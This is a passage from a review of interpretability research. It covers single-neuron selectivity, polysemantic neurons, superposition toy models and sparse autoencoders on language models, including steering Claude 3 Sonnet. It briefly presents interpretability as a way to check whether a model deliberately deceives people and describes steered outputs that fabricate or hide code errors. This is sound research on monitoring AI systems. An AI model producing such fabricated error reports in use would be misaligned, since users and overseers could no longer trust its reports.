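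The rotated units matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the originals, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the two sets of units should have matched about as many. Bau's group concluded that training had aligned this network's neuron axes with concepts people can name.

The two experiments conflict on whether neurons are more meaningful than random directions. Bau's is the stronger evidence because it used a fixed score rather than an observer's impression of a handful of images. But its rotation test covered only one layer of one network, and even a meaningful direction scores zero if it represents something outside the list of 1,197 concepts. A fifth of the concepts were still detected after the rotation, so some random directions are meaningful by this measure too.

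How well concepts align with the neuron axes also depends on how a network is trained. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. Bau's group suggested that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns. If so, a network can carry the same concepts with or without neurons that match them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) accordingly notes that a rotation is enough to make neurons respond to several unrelated features, even if the feature directions do not overlap.

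*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) extended Bau's finding from classifiers to networks that generate images. Using the same method, it found units that match concepts such as trees, though the networks had not been explicitly trained to represent them.

### The sentiment neuron

One of the most striking single neurons of the period came from a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear readout on the units' activities to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out for how much it contributed to the readout.

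A threshold on the sentiment unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a readout using all 4,096 units. Radford's group concluded that this unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

The researchers also held the unit at a fixed value while the model wrote reviews. At +1, the model wrote praise such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints, although some included a positive sentence. The unit therefore affected the model's output, which top-activating examples cannot show. The experiment resembles Salzman's stimulation of motion neurons in monkeys.

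Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the sentiment neuron in 2019. The original work had compared that one unit with all 4,096 units, but not with the other 4,095. If the others could classify the reviews nearly as well without it, the neuron would be a convenient place to read sentiment but not the only place the model stored it. The neuron's good score could not rule this out.

### Removing the selective units

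If selective neurons are the right units of explanation, removing them should do more damage than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation, which here meant fixing a unit's activity at zero. They used three image classifiers of increasing size. For each unit they calculated a selectivity index modelled on those of neuroscience:

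selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

M is the unit's average activity for the class of images that activates it most, and R is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to one class only.

Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In the smallest network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the middle one it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The largest showed no clear relationship. Morcos's group saw this as consistent with the recordings by Rigotti, Mante and Raposo, in which populations of weakly selective cells carried the information needed for a task.

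Morcos's group also found that networks that learn general rules depend less on single units than networks that memorise. They produced memorising networks by shuffling the labels of the training images, and these failed sooner as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, the five that generalised best also withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst. Methods that explain a network through its selective neurons may therefore work least well on the networks that perform best. The group warned that synthesising optimal inputs for single units could mislead for this reason.

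This can be consistent with the sentiment neuron because the two experiments tested different things. Radford's group forced a unit to an extreme value, which shows that it can influence the output. Morcos's group removed units, which shows whether the network can manage without them. A unit might influence the output and still be dispensable if other units carry the same information. Zhou's scene network, for example, had 15 units for buildings, so removing one would leave 14.

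This kind of redundancy is the main objection to Morcos's result. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos acknowledged that it can make single-unit ablation misleading, and cited work in which removing many units at once suggested that selectivity does help. They therefore trained networks with an added penalty that could raise or lower selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need class-selective units to perform well, and these units sometimes impair performance. The paper calls the focus on them a possible "red herring". *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that they do matter early in training.

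The index also measures selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects grass might have an average activity of 6 for five outdoor classes out of ten and 0 for the rest. Its selectivity would be only 0.38, although its meaning is clear. Morcos's group said that their result might not hold for features, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita in which removing units tuned to orientation, as Hubel and Wiesel's cells were, hurt accuracy more than removing units with weak orientation tuning.

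### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the method of top-activating examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In a collection drawn from Wikipedia, they described events on particular dates, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

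A researcher with any one of these collections would have given the neuron a confident label, and a different one each time. To find out how common this is, the group had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was random:

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
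| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Across four collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi's group attributed the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together and each collection occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours at the edge of that region, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction represents anything. Annotators also varied in how readily they saw patterns. One found them in 23 of 40 sets, and another in 23 of 24.

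Some directions did have a stable meaning. The group checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value increased. In any one collection, about a quarter of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The trend held across all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, when almost none would be expected by chance. Looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these cases, because a sentence involves many concepts at once.

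This helps to explain why Szegedy's and Bau's results conflict. Szegedy correctly observed that random directions look as meaningful as neurons to someone reading the top examples, and Bolukbasi's table reproduces this with numbers. But if people find a pattern in about four out of five sets however the researcher chooses the direction, the test can't show that random directions and neurons are equally meaningful. Bau's score checks a unit against labelled concepts across a whole collection, so it could detect a difference that people reading the top examples would miss.

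The BERT result concerns only the 768 coordinates of the model's final output for a sentence, so it does not prove that neuron axes are never special. Neuron axes are usually expected to matter because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which these coordinates do not do. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) later used the other method, synthesising inputs for BERT's neurons and comparing them with the model's representations of real words. Inputs made for a single neuron generally did not correspond to any word, but inputs made for groups of 250 to 450 neurons came close.

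## Polysemantic neurons and superposition, 2016 to 2022

Some artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, so methods that give each neuron one label fail on them. At first, researchers described these neurons case by case. In 2020, a group at OpenAI proposed superposition as a cause. In 2022, a group at Anthropic built small networks in which they could observe superposition directly.

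### Neurons with several kinds of input

Activation maximisation produces one image per neuron, so it suits a neuron that detects one kind of thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that an image classifier's output neuron for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front. Their algorithm synthesised a separate image for each type of input that activates a neuron, including eight for the grocery store neuron. These images had more natural colours and more coherent layouts than those from earlier methods.

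The eight facets share one label because they all show grocery stores, but other neurons have no such label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah had already discussed this neuron in the 2017 article on feature visualisation. The images made to activate it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no property in common. *Zoom In* called such neurons polysemantic.

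For comparison, another InceptionV1 neuron responds to a single concept, dog heads, whether they face left or right. Earlier layers detect the two orientations along separate, mirrored paths, and this neuron combines them.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

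Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and thought most of them were understandable. They gave seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, and took several of their methods from visual neuroscience. When they rotated an image that activated one curve neuron, that neuron's activity gradually fell while the activity of the neuron for the next angle rose, much like neurons B and C in the three-neuron example. But they considered features the basic units of a network, and defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which may or may not be the axis of a single neuron.

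### Adding directions together

Language researchers had long worked with directions. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Subtracting the embedding of *man* from that of *king* and adding that of *woman* gives roughly the embedding of *queen*, so the difference between *woman* and *man* acts as a gender direction. The individual coordinates have no special status, because if they were mixed together, the next set of weights could undo the mixing.

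An ambiguous word such as *bank* has one embedding but several meanings. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved that, under a simplified mathematical model of how text arises, the word's embedding is approximately a sum of one vector per meaning, weighted by how often each meaning occurs (as summarised by Shi and colleagues). Arora's group recovered the separate vectors by sparse coding, the kind of method Olshausen and Field had applied to photographs.

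*Zoom In* reported something similar in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One neuron detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, and there is no such car neuron. Olah and colleagues argued that this mixing is in some sense deliberate, because the network had already separated cars from everything else before combining them with dogs.

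They suggested that the arrangement saves neurons for more important tasks. It should do little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, since a later layer can still recover the dog signal. It is also geometrically feasible, because although a space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The evidence at this stage came from one circuit in one network, and it did not show that the mixing improves the network's performance.

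### CLIP's multimodal neurons

In 2021 the same research programme also found highly specific neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI system trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described a neuron that responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders and an image of the word "spider". They compared it with the Halle Berry cell. They found no Jennifer Aniston neuron, but a neuron for her television series, *Friends*, responds to her.

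In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76 per cent interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6 per cent. Because the sample is small, the share of interpretable neurons in the whole layer could be between 64 and 88 per cent. They based these judgements on synthesised images and the photographs and words that activated each neuron most. The 76 per cent figure may be too high, given Bolukbasi's results on top examples.

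The group tested a Donald Trump neuron more thoroughly by hand-labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that drove it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. It responded more weakly to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and images of rainbow flags pushed its activity below zero.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* rejects the term "grandmother neuron" because these neurons also respond to associated things. Jeffrey Bowers would reply that a grandmother cell can also respond to associated things. Goh's group also thought the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into these neurons. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, not with a neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence.

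Some of CLIP's knowledge seemed to have no neuron of its own. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that the model could often tell that a personal photograph came from San Francisco. Their summary, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that they found neither a San Francisco neuron nor a neat combination of neurons for concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction or some more complicated shape.

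### A network with known features

Such suspicions are hard to test in a real model because nobody knows which features it represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features and training small networks to store them.

Each input is a list of n feature values, x₁ to xₙ. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, I, which sets how heavily its errors count.

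The network has to compress these n values into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recover them. Training gives each feature i a direction Wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The hidden vector h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

To read feature i, the network takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, with the feature's own direction as the weights, and adds a constant bᵢ. It then applies the function ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

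reading of feature i = ReLU(Wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce the loss, which adds up the errors over all features:

loss = sum of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − reading of feature i)²

Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU. With 20 features and five dimensions, this linear network always stored only the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did too as sparsity increased further.

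Adding a feature removes the loss from leaving it out. But if its direction overlaps with those of other features, their readings pick up some of its activity, and this interference raises the loss. In a linear network, the interference always raises the loss at least as much as adding the feature lowers it. The ReLU changes this balance by removing any interference that makes an inactive feature's reading negative. A slightly negative constant can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the correct readings too.

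Sparsity matters because the ReLU works best when only one feature is active. If each of 20 features is active 1 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and fewer than 2 per cent have two or more.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. To make counting easy, let each feature, f₁ and f₂, be either 0 or 1, independently of the other. The network stores a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so the two directions point opposite ways along one line. It reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). For 10,000 inputs, the expected counts are:

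| Active features | h | Reading | Inputs if each is active 1% of the time | Inputs if each is active 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | Neither (correct) | 9,801 | 2,500 |
| Only f₁ | 1 | Only f₁ (correct) | 99 | 2,500 |
| Only f₂ | −1 | Only f₂ (correct) | 99 | 2,500 |
| Both | 0 | Neither (wrong) | 1 | 2,500 |

The code fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is the same as when neither is active. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, which gives two wrong values per 10,000 inputs. At 50 per cent, both are active on a quarter of inputs, which gives 5,000 wrong values per 10,000 inputs.

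The network could instead store f₁ perfectly and always read f₂ as 0. It would then make 100 errors at 1 per cent activity and 5,000 at 50 per cent. Sharing therefore makes one-fiftieth as many errors when the features are rare, and no fewer when they are common.

The ReLU is essential to this. Without a ReLU or a threshold, the best linear estimate of f₁ from h is p + h/2, where p is the probability that a feature is active. At 1 per cent activity, this gives 0.51 when only f₁ is active and −0.49 when only f₂ is. Shi and colleagues show that this linear readout accounts for exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout accounts for 99 per cent at 1 per cent activity, but none at 50 per cent activity, where it does no better than always guessing the average.

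The squared errors, added over both features and 10,000 inputs, are:

| Method | Each active 1% of the time | Each active 50% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both features stored, ReLU readout | 2 | 5,000 |
| Both features stored, best linear readout | 99 | 2,500 |
| Only f₁ stored, f₂ read as 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Only f₁ stored, f₂ read as its average | 99 | 2,500 |

With a linear readout, sharing the dimension has the same total error as giving it to one feature and guessing the average for the other. With the ReLU, sharing beats reading f₂ as 0 if the features are active less than half the time, and beats guessing the average if they are active less than a third of the time.

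A layer may therefore contain a feature even if a linear estimate of it scores poorly. Comparing h with a threshold of 0.5 would detect f₁ just as well as the ReLU does, but thresholding is also nonlinear.

### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Whether a feature gets a dimension also depends on its importance. In the two-feature case, let f₁ have importance 1 and f₂ importance I. Always reading f₂ as 0 then gives an average loss of I × p per input, and dropping f₁ instead gives p. Sharing the dimension gives (1 + I) × p², because both features are read wrongly whenever both are active.

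If each feature is active 20 per cent of the time, these formulas make sharing the best option for any I between 0.25 and 4. Below 0.25 it is better to drop f₂, and above 4 it is better to give f₂ the whole dimension. For features active 1 per cent of the time, sharing is best over a much wider range, from about 0.01 to 99. At 50 per cent activity, it is never the best option.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with many combinations of importance and sparsity and found the same three outcomes. The boundaries between the outcomes appeared sharp, so the researchers called the shift from one to another a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

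Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced these results and calculated the loss exactly for a version without the constants b. In a comment published with the paper, he reported that some of the changes are gradual. He also found a fourth outcome, "confused feature", in which the network points both features in the same direction and stores roughly their sum. This can happen when both features are important and often active. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also repeated the experiments and found that the boundaries moved considerably with the activation function.

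### The shapes that features form

With more dimensions, the features arranged themselves in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / (sum over all features j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²)

Here |Wᵢ| is the length of the feature's direction, and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to a length of 1. The sum in the denominator measures how much all the features, including feature i, extend along that direction. If two features of length 1 point opposite ways, each contributes 1 to the sum, so each has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 of a dimension.

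The fractions clustered at a few values, each of which corresponds to a shape:

| Arrangement of the directions | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The triangle works like the opposite pair. If only the first of its three features is active, with a value of 1, the weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so all three readings are correct. If two are active at 1, each has a reading of 0.5. If all three are active at 1, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

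In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so one active feature adds about 0.31 to the weighted sum of each neighbour. The network removes this interference with a negative constant and lengthens the directions to compensate for the constant.

The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how charges that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The group warned that the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy model. Later research supports their caution. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model with a different loss that forms large shared blocks instead of small shapes, and another in which correlated features form clusters and circles.

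Correlations between features also affect how the original model arranges them. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. Otherwise, the network places them close together or merges them into one. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, for example, their features would be good candidates for sharing a dimension.

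### Neurons in the toy models

In the networks described so far, individual neurons have no special role, because rotating all the directions together would leave the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks that apply a ReLU to each hidden unit, which gives the neuron axes a special role. When features were active often, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, neurons began to represent several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron at once. Feature sparsity might explain why researchers find both single-feature and polysemantic neurons in real models.

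They then tested whether a network can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. This normally takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 features. But when the features were sparse, networks with 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 20.

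Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest responses would come from its main feature, and the other features would appear only among its weaker responses. A researcher who looked only at the neuron's top-activating examples would give it one label.

Later attempts to show computation in superposition have been harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues review a 2025 experiment in which a network with 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 separate functions. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computed 50 of them perfectly and left out the rest. A 2026 analysis found that the experiment's design had added some linear mixing to the task, and that the advantage disappeared without it. In another 2026 study, which used the task without mixing, a loss based on squared errors led the network to compute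 half the functions and drop the others. A loss based on the fourth power of errors, which penalizes large errors more, led it to spread each function over five to seven neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity describes how a neuron responds, while superposition describes how many features a layer represents. Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but other causes can too.

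A rotation is the simplest example. Suppose a layer has two features and two neurons, with these activities:

neuron 1 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2
neuron 2 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons respond to both features, so each would look polysemantic if inspected alone. But the two feature directions are perpendicular, so both features can be recovered exactly, even when both are active. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives f₁, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives f₂. The one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂ loses this information when both features are active.

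Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by chance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The random starting weights sometimes placed several features on the same neuron, and a penalty that encourages sparse activity, or noise during training, then kept them there. A larger network would not necessarily separate the features, because a shortage of neurons was not the cause.

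Some neurons may also combine variables because the calculation requires it. One way to multiply x by y is to subtract (x − y)² from (x + y)² and divide by four. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² responds to both x and y, even though the layer needs to represent only two variables. Whether we call this neuron polysemantic depends on whether we count x + y as a feature, as with the "praise" cell in the discussion of mixed selectivity.

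To rule out such cases, Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder can recover every feature to within a stated error. To show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, a researcher has to count the recoverable features. By this standard, the polysemantic neurons in the CLIP sample are compatible with superposition but don't demonstrate it.

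### Superposition in trained models

The toy models show that training can produce superposition in some networks. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition was also likely to occur in real models, mainly because the toy models reproduced patterns that researchers had already seen in real neurons. They were much less sure whether the geometry would be the same.

They also argued that language models would benefit from sharing dimensions because many of their features must be extremely sparse. Models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, whose names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens. A neuron dedicated to one such person would almost never be active. This argument makes superposition plausible but is not a measurement of it.

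The strongest quantitative test of superposition by 2026 concerns how a language model's loss falls as its layers get wider. One toy model predicts that, when superposition is strong, the loss is inversely proportional to layer width. Shi and colleagues report that measurements on openly available language models support this prediction. But the comparison counts each vocabulary token as one feature and examines only the language-model head, the last step, which scores every possible next token. It does not directly test the intermediate layers, where researchers found most of the puzzling neurons.

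Superposition might also help explain why tiny, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network, since such a change can activate many overlapping directions at once. In the toy models, vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to apply this to real networks because there are convincing explanations that do not involve superposition.

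By 2026, researchers had still not measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or chance. Evidence also suggests that language models do not represent every feature as a single direction. Some quantities vary along curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions.

More direct evidence would require finding the features of a trained model, and superposition makes this difficult. If all the directions were perpendicular, a researcher could find them one at a time, removing each without disturbing the others, but removing a direction that overlaps with others also removes part of them. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because they hoped to show that the model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and thought the list would be a big step towards that.

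They considered training models without superposition, which they expected to be feasible but to hurt performance. The alternative was to leave a model as it is and search its activation vectors for the feature directions. This is the sparse coding problem, with activations in place of photographs. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture tried this first on artificial data, where they knew the true features, and had some early success with a sparse autoencoder.

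## Feature directions put to the test, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic first tried to train language models without superposition, but abandoned the approach. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to keep very few neurons active, in the extreme case only one at a time. This eliminated superposition, but neurons could still be polysemantic.

They explained the result using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over n tokens, including the correct one, has a loss of ln n. If the neuron fires only for A, the loss is zero for A and ln 3 for the other three, which averages 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model is always left with two possible tokens, and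 the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features.

Anthropic then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of a small ordinary model. A separate group that included Lee Sharkey published similar work at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

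### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activation vectors. It approximates each vector x as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of F learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each d is a feature direction of length 1, and each f is the feature's activity for this input. The formula is Olshausen and Field's, with activation vectors in place of image patches. Their program searched for the best coefficients for every patch, whereas an SAE calculates them in one step:

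fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant, so each feature's activity is a linear readout with negative values set to zero. Bricken's group preferred this weak method partly because a more powerful one might recover features that the language model itself could not use, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's layers.

Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to reduce a loss with two terms:

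loss = |x − reconstruction|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The second term, the activity penalty, pushes most of the f values to zero.

An SAE learns more directions than the layer has neurons because a larger set can give a sparser description. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activation vector is (3, 4). If the SAE has only the two neuron axes as directions, it needs activities of 3 and 4, which total 7. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature reconstructs the vector exactly, and the total falls to 5. The larger set also allows for superposition, which needs more directions than dimensions.

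The activity penalty makes the SAE slightly underestimate how strongly the feature is present. With λ set to 1, the lowest loss for this vector comes at an activity of 4.5 instead of 5. The loss has no term for meaning or for the model's output, so researchers have to test separately whether the directions make sense to people and whether the model uses them.

### Features in a one-layer model

Bricken's group studied a language model with one MLP layer, the part made of ordinary artificial neurons. The layer had 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

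One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature. The share was 25 per cent where the feature was barely active and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

No neuron matched this feature. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had a substantial weight in the feature's direction. When the group trained a second model from a different random start and fitted a new SAE to it, a very similar feature appeared, and the two features' activities had a correlation of 0.91.

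These cases were hand-picked, so the group also had one of its members rate random features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw inputs from the whole range of activity, to avoid the weakness of relying on top-activating examples. He scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons, and the group considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

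A test using Anthropic's language model Claude gave a similar result. Claude read a written description of a unit and judged which next tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The human rating is weaker evidence because the rater was a member of the team, but the gap is large and appeared with both methods.

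It is less clear how much of the layer the features explain. Replacing the layer's activity with a reconstruction from 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a reconstruction from 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. Bricken's group warned against reading too much into these percentages, because many rare features may account for the remaining loss.

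### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active features per token, and its reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

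| Features in the SAE | Features that were never active in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other mistakes in code.

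To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers fixed their activities at artificial values, a method called steering. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum. When they set the code error feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. A third feature responded to functions that add. When the researchers activated it while the model was evaluating a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

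These results are stronger evidence than a list of top-activating examples, because the researchers named each feature from the inputs that activate it and then predicted its effects elsewhere. But the activities were far outside the normal range, so, as with the sentiment neuron, the results don't show how much the model relies on these directions in ordinary use.

The researchers also took features at their natural strength and set them to zero. When the model completed "John feels" after John had said he wanted to be alone, the two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting time alone and one for sadness.

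The team compared random features with random neurons from the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Features also scored better than neurons for interpretability, although this time Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rated them instead of a person.

Even the largest SAE lacked features for many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. The chance passed one half when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features that were ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million such features, so a concept had to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. A concept that appears once in a billion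 tokens would need an SAE with about a billion active features for the same chance.

This is a serious obstacle to compiling the complete list of features that Elhage's group had wanted as a safety guarantee. A model may represent a concept as a combination of broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City, so failing to find a dedicated feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks it.

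### Splitting and absorption

The San Francisco features are an example of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. In the one-layer model, the SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. An SAE with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

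Some of these distinctions are useful to the model. Its tokeniser groups neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit, and the digit feature favours digits much less as the next token. Bricken's group conjectured that the model has an ideal set of fine-grained features that a small SAE merges and a large one separates. Another explanation is that the loss itself encourages splitting. In the two-neuron example, adding a direction that pointed at (3, 4) reduced the penalty whether or not that direction meant anything. Splitting therefore makes it hard to say how many features a model has.

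Splitting would be harmless if the narrow features only divided up the cases the broad one covered. A worse problem is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A feature appears to represent a general property, such as a word beginning with S, but does not activate on certain words that have the property, because narrower features for those words represent the property instead.

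This happens because the loss penalizes total activity. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, g and s. The activation vector for *short* is then g + s. An SAE that learned g and s would need two active features for this word, with a total activity of 2. An SAE that learned g and the combined direction (g + s)/√2 would need only one, with an activity of 1.41. Both reconstruct every word exactly, but the second has the lower loss, and its "begins with S" feature does not respond to *short*.

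A feature can stay inactive in some cases where its property is present, and anyone who used it to detect the property would miss those cases without warning. The early papers already contained examples. The Arabic script feature missed some instances of the prefix *al-*, and another feature responded in exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded only to apostrophes but not to all of them, while other features covered apostrophes in particular contractions. A feature can be highly specific, meaning that the property is present whenever the feature is active, without being sensitive, meaning that the feature is active whenever the property is present. Templeton's group measured specificity and acknowledged that it had trouble measuring sensitivity.

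### Different runs and random networks

If an SAE discovered a model's real features, training it again should give the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random starting values. About 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs for SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B.

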